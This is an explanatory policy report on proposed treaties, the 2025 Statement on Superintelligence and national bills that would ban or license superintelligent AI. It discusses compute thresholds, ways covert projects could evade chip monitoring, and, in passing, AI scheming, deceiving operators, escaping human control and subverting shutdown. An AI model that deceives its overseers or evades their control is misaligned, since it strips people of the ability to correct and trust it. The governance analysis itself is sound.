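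Under the oversight treaty, development may continue unless the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, in which case the state must make sure that it pauses. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore lead to an examination, whereas MIRI's draft makes the same run illegal because of its size.

The proposal is less clear about who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But states must impose a pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. The two rules conflict whenever the tests are inconclusive, which may be often. Scholefield and colleagues themselves call testing an immature science and cite the British institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty might stop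 almost every advanced model if developers must convince the institutes, but almost none if the institutes must prove danger.

Other proposals combine the two approaches. Scholefield and colleagues review earlier drafts, including one by Tolga Bilge, a co-author of *A Narrow Path*, that would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would forbid all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They reject this exemption in their own treaty, so an international laboratory would face the same audits as a company.

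### Better methods would erode the limits

In recent years, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 chips can perform in two weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a sevenfold saving on its own, according to the same research.

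Miotti proposes lowering the cap every year. This would work only for a while, because the cap would eventually reach ordinary computers, which no government could or should monitor. MIRI's draft therefore tries to slow the progress itself, through the research restrictions and the list of approved techniques for monitored runs. If these measures work, the thresholds will stay meaningful for much longer.

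Restrictions on research are the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. A new training method may begin as an idea shared by three people with ordinary computers, and the commentary concedes that intelligence services could miss a project that small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance, some aimed at secret projects and others at known laboratories, but inspectors have not yet tried most of them on AI research.

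MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. But in late 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic and tentatively attributed most of the company's faster progress to help from AI. A treaty signed now would therefore have to restrict what existing models may work on, as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and warned that such controls would be more invasive.

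### Inspectors may miss hidden chips

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Governments could find more, because they can demand sales records and search buildings, while Epoch AI relies on public records and satellite images. Still, MIRI estimates in its draft that smugglers may have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them in one place could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in an afternoon.

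A cluster of that size is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a town and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Smaller clusters are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search becomes intractable at low thresholds, since small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check. But it notes that if states control the supply of new chips, they need to find hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. AI chips typically last a few years, so a secret stock would lose much of its value over time.

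Distributed training, which links many small sites into one large run, could undermine this defence. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that compute thresholds work only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. If either condition fails, states can lower the permitted cluster size, but this requires more intrusive monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes seriously Mueller's sceptical view that AI compute is "just distributed computing", which no one could govern without controlling all of it. The paper also warns that large training runs could become difficult to detect within a decade.

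MIRI replies that an evader has to hide people as well as machines. A large secret network would need many technicians, and the draft treaty offers asylum to anyone who reports a violation. This makes a big covert project risky to run, especially in a country that people can leave, but less so in a state that keeps its scientists on a military base.

### How would the halt end?

MIRI intends its halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. The articles contain no test for when that is. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions: a research field with a record, over several years, of solving problems in controlling AI; agreement among experts that the methods work; strong protection against misuse; and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. These conditions are not in the articles, so the Council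 need not apply them. It could end the halt by consensus before any are met, and either country could prolong the halt even if all are met.

The draft could at least have specified who assesses the evidence and how often. There is a case for leaving the decision itself to better-informed people later, because the science barely exists and a test written in 2025 might have been a bad one. Miotti's draft is slightly better here because it assigns the decision to an agency and requires "compelling evidence", although the agency does not yet exist and the phrase is undefined.

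Some critics think a halt would delay the safety research needed to end it, because more capable AI systems could do much of that research. They expect a short pause followed by careful progress to bring a solution sooner than decades without new models. Scher and colleagues answer that systems capable enough to solve the problem may already be too dangerous to trust with it, and that weaker ones may not help much. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. Neither side can yet prove its point, because the dispute depends on how future systems will behave. The restrictions on research would certainly hinder some safety work, however, because methods that make AI safer often resemble methods that make it more capable.

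### Would the United States and China sign?

MIRI's draft treaty depends on two rivals, the United States and China, and would require the United States to give up its lead. When Scher and colleagues republished it in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still acknowledged that the political will did not exist. The draft gives states a reason to join by letting only members buy and use AI chips, under supervision. This could persuade a small country, but it would do less to persuade the United States and China, which already have the chips.

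MIRI replies that support for a policy is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a near miss could change minds quickly. This has happened with some arms control agreements, but that does not make it likely here. MIRI also offers a more practical answer, a plan in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. They would then open direct lines between officials and tell each other about large training runs. Only after that would they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.

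Relations between the US and Chinese governments shifted in autumn 2026. In mid-September, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reported that each saw the other as the problem. Nine days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to talks, which the White House expected to begin by November. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). China's official record of the meeting adds little detail.

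That same week, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. These steps belong at most to the first of MIRI's stages, well before any limit on training.

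## Is the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence a call for a ban?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a public appeal for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". More than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities had signed it, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They want the prohibition to stay in place at least until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and the plan has "strong public buy-in".

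The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, as worded, calls for a ban, though its supporters disagree about this. It describes a prohibition that lasts until certain conditions are met, like the rule for new medicines, but one of its conditions is strong public buy-in, which medicines don't need for approval.

### What the text leaves open

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence in an introductory paragraph, outside the call itself, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A model that beats everyone at mathematics and programming but negotiates badly would not meet this definition, so its developer could continue developing it.

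The scientific condition would require scientists to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, which is a harder test to meet than agreement that they could. Suppose researchers find a reliable method of control that takes six months of extra work. Scientists might all accept that a careful company could succeed with it, yet doubt that every company in a race would take the six months. Their agreement would then depend on law and competition as much as on technical results.

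No one would have to end the prohibition once both conditions were met. The words "not lifted before" set the earliest point at which it could be lifted, but no deadline.

The statement does not specify who would decide whether its conditions have been met. A national academy, a UN panel and a survey of AI researchers might each find a consensus at a different time, and "public" could mean Americans or everyone on Earth. The statement also does not specify who would impose the prohibition, how they would detect a breach or what the penalty would be. The treaty drafts devote many of their articles to these matters.

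The statement's most awkward gap is that it doesn't specify what would trigger the prohibition, since a developer may not know beforehand which training run would produce a superintelligence. The commentator Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, interprets it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* as covering any action with a substantial chance of directly causing one. Mowshowitz adds that critics who think superintelligence is many years away should expect no real effect on AI development until then. That was more reassuring in October 2025 than it is now, because Anthropic has since met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, and it is no longer obvious which projects are far from triggering the prohibition.

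### A ban or a safety requirement?

Both news organisations and the statement's organisers described it as a call for a ban. Bloomberg Law's headline was *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Max Tegmark, then president of the Future of Life Institute, said in the launch press release that "experts want to ban it", and the institute later sent a newsletter headed *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called the proposal a moratorium.

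Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, says in the press release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). He calls it a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its developers, might cause human extinction. The institute's website now dates the press release to March 2026.

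Russell has a point that the statement does not propose a moratorium in the usual sense. A moratorium usually suspends something people already do, for a fixed period, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence and the statement gives no end date. But his description of the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures fits the prohibition's purpose better than its form, because a rule that required only such measures would let a company go ahead once it had them. Under the statement, a company with excellent safety measures would still be in breach if most scientists remained unconvinced or the public objected, and the breach would begin when it started development, long before it had a product to sell.

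Tegmark moved towards Russell's reading in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In Shapira's transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark argues that a law need not define superintelligence. Companies would instead have to convince an "FDA for AI" that a powerful system would not, for instance, teach terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrow the US government. Independent experts with no money at stake would decide. Tegmark compared this with nuclear power, where, he said, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

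Ball replied that this was a licensing regime, and Tegmark agreed that he had modelled it on the rules for other technologies. His proposal covers more systems than the statement does, since an "FDA for AI" would examine any model that credible experts thought dangerous, including many far below superintelligence. It is also more lenient, because a single company could earn permission with its own evidence, while the statement provides only for lifting the prohibition as a whole. Ball remarked at the end, fairly, that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

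### What public buy-in adds

Proof of safety could not by itself satisfy the second condition, strong public buy-in. Suppose a developer proved, to every scientist's satisfaction, that its superintelligence would always obey the company. People who expected to lose their jobs to it could still oppose it. People who distrusted the company might object more strongly than before, because the superintelligence's obedience would give the company enormous power.

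The signatories' motives show why the organisers wanted the condition. Tegmark said in the debate that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried mainly about loss of control. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, feared that American workers would come to depend on handouts. Religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. A proof of safety would address Mullen's main worry but do little to address the others' concerns.

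Ball considers this kind of veto dangerous. If the nine Supreme Court justices had to vote on whether a useful future model would take over the world, he would expect them all to say no. But a panel that included union representatives could block the model if asked whether it might eliminate jobs. Tegmark accepts that this could happen and proposes starting with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the government. That requirement does not include public buy-in.

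A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably few had strong public buy-in before they were developed. People came to accept cars by driving them, and a prohibition on development would rule out that kind of experience. Tegmark answers the general point by arguing that learning from mistakes worked well for fire and cars, but is a bad strategy for a technology where the first serious mistake could be the last.

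An advertising campaign could also win public buy-in without making anything safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, remembers hearing at the company that "we need to sell the public on AGI" or people would not let OpenAI build it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human abilities in every area.) This risk is a good reason to require scientific consensus as well as public buy-in.

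### Who signed and who did not

The launch signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the Vatican's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. Within weeks, some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed, as had Peng Zhang, who heads the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

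The statement had close to 65,000 signatures when the newsletter appeared and 134,015 by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters. Anyone can sign, though the institute checks email addresses and removes duplicates. At least 5,000 of the signatures came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The total therefore measures how far the appeal has spread, not what experts as a group believe.

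Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" but proposed no rule. The institute did not list any of them among the prominent signatories of the 2025 statement. Amodei later described a pause as infeasible and undesirable, which suggests one reason.

Ball and Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, openly opposed the statement. Krishnan called it a "Stop AI" letter. That label is hard to reconcile with the text, which does not propose restricting existing AI.

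### What the poll can show

The institute released a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. It ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025, and participants read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before answering. These are the main results in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025):

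- 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never come at all;
- 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation;
- 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

The wording matters more than chance, which would shift the figures by only about two percentage points either way in a random sample of this size. As the institute summarises it, the 64% option mentions safety but not the possible downsides of waiting, such as later cures for diseases. It also combines people who would accept superhuman AI one day with people who never would. For expert-level AI, the institute reports the two groups separately, at 40% and 17%. The launch press release did not mention the "never" group and described the whole 64% as waiting for scientific agreement.

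Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" seems to come from subtracting the 5% from 100%. If so, it counts everyone who was unsure as not wanting a race. Polls in 2023 found between 51% and 61% support for a pause, depending partly on how the pollsters described the experts on each side. A ten-point gap between two surveys on this subject may therefore mean little.

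The two large figures add up to 137%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 37% of the sample wanted both regulated development of AI and superhuman AI held back. These answers are consistent because the first is about AI in general. But respondents did not have to choose between a ban and strict regulation, so the poll can't show which they prefer. It is good evidence that very few Americans wanted companies to go as fast as they could, and that strong public buy-in did not exist in October 2025.

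### Objections to the statement

Ball's main complaint in the debate was that someone would have to write the ban into law. He imagined a model that solves famous problems in mathematics, reasons about law better than any lawyer and speeds up AI research. He thinks such a model could be harmless, but a statute might define superintelligence broadly enough to forbid it.

Tegmark answered that the vagueness was deliberate. On social media he compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters could demand a ban without first defining "child" or "labour". Lawmakers settled the details once enough people wanted a law. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. The comparison justifies publishing an appeal without a legal draft, but it gives little reason to expect a workable law to follow, because lawmakers would have to define superintelligence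 without having seen an example, whereas reformers could point to children already working in factories.

Ball's second objection, which surprised some signatories, was to the provision for lifting the ban. He would have kept quiet if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. But to find out whether a superintelligence is safe, he argued, researchers must build at least large parts of it and test them in confinement. If only an approved group may do so, that group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Kokotajlo had assumed that the conditions were there to win over people like Ball.

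A strict prohibition on development would stop some of the experiments that might produce a scientific consensus. Researchers could still test control methods on weaker models, but they might never agree on whether the results would apply to superintelligence.

Ball also expects an effective ban to need a global organisation with almost unchecked power. The blogger Scott Alexander questioned whether a ban would have to take that form, and asked why it would be worse than doing nothing. Others noted that governments already ban unsafe technologies without such an organisation. MIRI's draft treaty partly supports Ball's view, since it gives the United States and China control over everyone's large training runs. But the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would rely on national safety institutes, so a powerful central body is not the only design proposed.

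Some supporters concede much of this. The host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, which republished the debate as *Superintelligence*, signed the statement but accepts that it will be hard to turn into policy and that a ban by one country alone would carry competitive risks.

### The 2023 pause letter and the call for red lines

Two earlier appeals asked for different things:

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Red lines call, September 2025 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
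|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | AI laboratories, with governments to step in if they refused | Governments | Nobody by name |
| What should stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Uses and behaviours for governments to choose | Developing superintelligence |
| When it should start | Immediately | After an agreement by the end of 2026 | No date |
| When it may end | After at least six months | Not specified | Once both conditions hold, at the earliest |

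The Future of Life Institute also organised the pause letter, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Russell signed that too, and defended it in similar terms. He told the World Economic Forum that people who thought it banned AI research had misunderstood, and that it was a request for time so that regulation could catch up. That defence was stronger for the 2023 letter, because it had a time limit and applied only to training the most powerful systems.

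No leading developer paused. When a World Economic Forum interviewer raised this with Russell, he called it "up for debate" and mentioned new Chinese rules that some people interpreted as a ban on large language models, though he did not know whether the letter had influenced them. Chinese companies still went on to build such models. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched xAI, the developer of Grok, the same year.

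Mowshowitz thinks the letter did lasting damage, because opponents have used it ever since to suggest that anyone worried about AI wants an immediate halt. But people inside the AI companies have revived the idea of slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

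Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the red lines call, which had more than 200 signatories, at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The call left governments to choose the lines but suggested several, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and forbidding systems that copy themselves without human control. It is closer in form to the EU's prohibited practices than to the superintelligence statement, because most of its examples concern what AI does rather than how capable it is.

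Governments will almost certainly miss its deadline. On 24 November 2026, with five weeks left, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

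In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed red lines on AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. That month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway also declared that AI must stay under human control, but their declaration forbids nothing in particular. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" efforts to set up a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His agreement with Xi Jinping on "joint guardrails" two months later suggests that he objects less to a deal between two governments.

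### What the organiser asks for now

Some legislators have since drafted prohibitions, and the institute has become more specific. Its current head, Anthony Aguirre, listed four demands during the same week at the UN (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). He said every country should require a licence before a company develops a system and again before release, make companies liable for harm and executives criminally liable for serious harm, and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also said countries should halt development of the most dangerous abilities, above all recursive self-improvement by AI. Four days later, his colleague Brakel repeated the last point in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), but called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

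The licences resemble the safety requirement that Russell described, while the halt is a ban with a more practical trigger. A company can't be sure whether its next model will be a superintelligence, but it knows whether it is using AI to improve AI. The leading developers all do so already, so a law would still have to specify how much to allow. Aguirre's list does not mention public buy-in.

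## How have legislators tried to write a prohibition into national law?

Four bills show how legislators have tried to put such demands into statute, though none has become law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have forbidden the release of a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would forbid companies to deploy a large model unless they take part in government tests. Two bills from September 2026, one in Congress and one in the British Parliament, would forbid the development of superintelligence. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) connects those two bills with growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

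A ban on development has to apply before there is a model to test, and much of the wording in the two later bills is meant to address this problem.

### California: no release at unreasonable risk

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A developer could not make such a model available to the public or to customers "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The same rule applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so it covered much of the internal use that rules on release do not.

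The rule was worded as a ban, but nobody could have applied it without assessing risk. If a developer estimated a one in 10,000 chance that its model would help someone black out a power grid within a year, the bill contained no figure to compare this with. Whether the risk was unreasonable would depend on factors such as the available safeguards and the model's benefits. The developer would judge this first, without needing permission, and the state's attorney general could sue if he or she disagreed.

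The maximum penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the first penalty could reach $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53, the transparency law that California passed a year later.

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting. He was right that compute is a poor measure of danger, but SB 1047 used it only to select models and then made the ban depend on their risk, which is roughly how Heim and Koessler recommend using it. Lowering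 the threshold would have addressed his concern about small models better than the veto did.

### Government tests without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though the energy secretary could propose another definition for Congress to approve. The Department of Energy would test these systems for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", such as a loss of control, a threat to critical infrastructure, or scheming, in which a model deceives its operators to pursue its own ends.

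According to LegisTrack, developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data, architecture and weights (the numerical values that training produces). Developers that failed to comply would be barred from deploying their systems. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. Over a year, the minimum fine would total $365 million, a little over 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion, though a court could impose more.

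The ban on deployment ends when the developer cooperates, whatever the tests find. If the department concluded that a model was likely to escape its operators' control, the developer could still sell it, and Congress would have to pass another law to stop the sale. The bill is therefore a conditional prohibition that any company can avoid by cooperating. The programme would mainly produce evidence, which the department would report to Congress with a plan for further oversight. That plan might include intervention at national level if AI approached superintelligence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

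This design avoids having to define acceptable risk before anyone knows how to measure it. The drawback is that the evidence could arrive after the model is in use. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter lists only one of the committee's 28 members as a cosponsor. A broader proposal also includes an Energy Department programme with the same name, according to a summary from Senator Blackburn's office.

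### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary one and a licensing system.

The permanent ban forbids any person or organisation from developing or deploying superintelligence. It is stricter in form than the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, because scientific consensus and public support would not lift it without another act of Congress.

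Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the temporary ban would immediately pause advanced AI systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same threshold, and a training run of that size is cheap enough for the pause to reach well beyond the few richest developers. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers could do nothing to bring that date forward, but a president who left the department's posts empty, or a Congress that refused to fund it, could prolong the pause for years, perhaps without meaning to.

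After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This process would closely resemble the licensing of new medicines, but its first step would come earlier.

The bill's treatment of dangerous abilities short of superintelligence is less clear. Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan, however, describes the last of these as a warning sign that the department would monitor. Today's chatbots can deceive people, so a ban on systems with that capacity would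 take most of them off the market, while a list of warning signs would leave them available under observation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, dated 3 September, suggests a middle course in which the new agency supervises the removal of abilities such as subverting a shutdown command.

Individuals who break the prohibition or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being dissolved. The summary compares these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

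In the Office of Senator Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors present the bill as a way to make developers keep their promises, quoting Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic's commitments to stop or pause if they could not keep their models safe. The bill goes further than those commitments. Its pause would begin for everyone at 10²⁵ operations, regardless of how safe a particular model was.

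### The American bill's prospects

Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that favors regulation, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some opponents, including people in the technology industry, reject a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of US foreign policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on one.

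On 23 September the bill did not yet have a number, and the Associated Press gave it "long odds" in a Congress controlled by Republicans. Democrats won both houses in November, as WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) notes, and take control in January 2027. But any bill the present Congress has not passed lapses on 3 January, so the sponsors of both federal bills would have to reintroduce them. A new bill would also need the signature of President Trump, who told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", unless two-thirds of each house overrode him.

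Sanders had already introduced a ban in March that would be much easier to apply. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI. An inspector can see whether someone is building a data centre. But the moratorium would not stop a company from training a more powerful model in the data centres it already has.

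### What counts as superintelligence?

A ban on superintelligence needs a definition, and the main proposals define it differently, some by comparing AI with human ability and others by the damage it could do. The sponsors of the American bill also changed their wording, or at least its emphasis, between announcing the bill and introducing it.

| Text | Superintelligence is AI that… | Does it cover a model already on sale? | Can anyone apply it before the system exists? |
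|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | No | No, and the statement has no other trigger |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Almost certainly not | No, so limits on compute take its place |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or can disempower humanity | Probably | No, but the pause on advanced AI needs no such test |
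| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September 2026 | beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or can destroy or disempower humanity | Arguably | No, but the 10²⁵ pause can apply first |
| ControlAI's draft of the UK bill, 2026 | can seriously damage UK security by defeating or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Arguably | No, so the draft also forbids steps towards it |

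The 3 September summary gives the broadest definition. Models already on sale match people at programming, mathematics, translation and many examinations, which would ordinarily count as a broad range of tasks. The summary also includes any system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level, so a developer would have to consider what its customers could add. Under this definition, the permanent ban might have removed the leading chatbots from sale, which does not fit well with a separate, temporary pause for advanced AI.

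The introduced bill's definition, as Stan reports it, is narrower because a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. What it covers depends on which humans are the standard. Suppose testers list 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beats the average adult at 80 of them but the best specialist at only 30. The model would count as a superintelligence only if the standard is the average adult. The result would also depend on how the testers count tasks, since running a small business for a year could be one task or fifty. The 2025 statement avoids most of this uncertainty by referring to "all humans" and "essentially all" tasks, but it covers fewer systems.

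Definitions based on damage avoid the question of which humans to compare a model with. Under MIRI's wording, a model that could destroy humanity would qualify even if it were poor at other tasks. But it is difficult to prove that a model has such an ability. The earlier American summary set a lower threshold by including the ability to disempower humanity by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", since undermining a government could mean much less than destroying it.

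British campaigners have tried more than one definition of superintelligence. An earlier amendment, supported by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, defined it as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. All three conditions had to hold. The later draft bill requires only that a system be able to seriously damage national security by getting past one of the listed authorities. It doesn't mention general intelligence, so a narrow system might qualify. For example, a program that controlled a swarm of armed drones well enough to overpower the police could meet the definition even if it couldn't hold a conversation. A more realistic case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated Critical for cyberattacks. A prosecutor could argue that a model able to break into well-defended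 systems can get past the intelligence services. The defence would reply that the model helps people to do this and that companies have safeguards, but the definition depends on what a system *can* do.

An official could not use any of these definitions to establish that a planned training run will produce a superintelligence. The American sponsors seem to expect the ban to fail in some cases, since the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. By then a developer would already have built what the law forbids. A development ban therefore needs a second trigger that applies earlier, and the British draft has the most elaborate set of such triggers.

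### The British bill's main offence

Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with supporting the drafting and describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international one.

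ControlAI's campaign draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, predates the bill's presentation to Parliament, so Parliament's printed version may differ. The draft needs at least one correction, because its penalty for neglecting safety precautions refers to a subsection that creates no offence.

Clause 7 of the draft makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Engaging in activities with "reckless disregard" for the risk of doing either is also an offence. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary code that claims to limit the risk is a defence to the intentional offence, so a company could not rely on its own developer framework.

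Clause 9 separately forbids anyone from deploying or operating a superintelligence. The bans bind the Crown, so the armed forces and intelligence services would also have to obey them. The draft specifies no conditions for lifting them.

### Precursor skills and resources

The draft deals with the problem of timing by restricting what its authors regard as steps towards superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to issue regulations that list four "precursor skills":

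- breaking into computer systems without authorisation;
- manipulating people into actions that foreseeably cause serious harm;
- acquiring enough money or credit to pay for infrastructure, services or staff;
- developing dangerous technology, such as chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

A skill counts only if the AI system can use it independently. The system still counts as independent if a person approves each step without thinking or fetches things at its direction.

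Work designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills counts as facilitating superintelligence. On a plain reading, a UK security firm would commit the intentional offence if it trained a model to break into consenting clients' networks unaided and report the weak points. The firm would be deliberately improving one of these skills, even if it had no interest in superintelligence, and the benefit to its clients is no defence. A firm that built a tool for human experts, who chose and directed each attack, would be less likely to be committing the offence.

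The skill of acquiring money could cover systems even further from the draft's purpose, such as an automated trading system that adapts to the market and earns enough to rent servers. The firm that runs it might argue that better trading does not meet the general definition of a precursor skill because it is not "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to superintelligence. However, the draft also requires the Home Secretary to list this skill, so the argument might fail. The regulations would need to be much more precise than the bill.

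The draft treats compute as a "precursor resource" but, unlike the two treaty drafts, sets no limit on it. The largest suppliers would have to record who uses their computing power, how much they use and, if known, for what purpose. Every supplier would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law. These monitoring duties are similar to those that banks have for money laundering.

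### The ban on automated AI research

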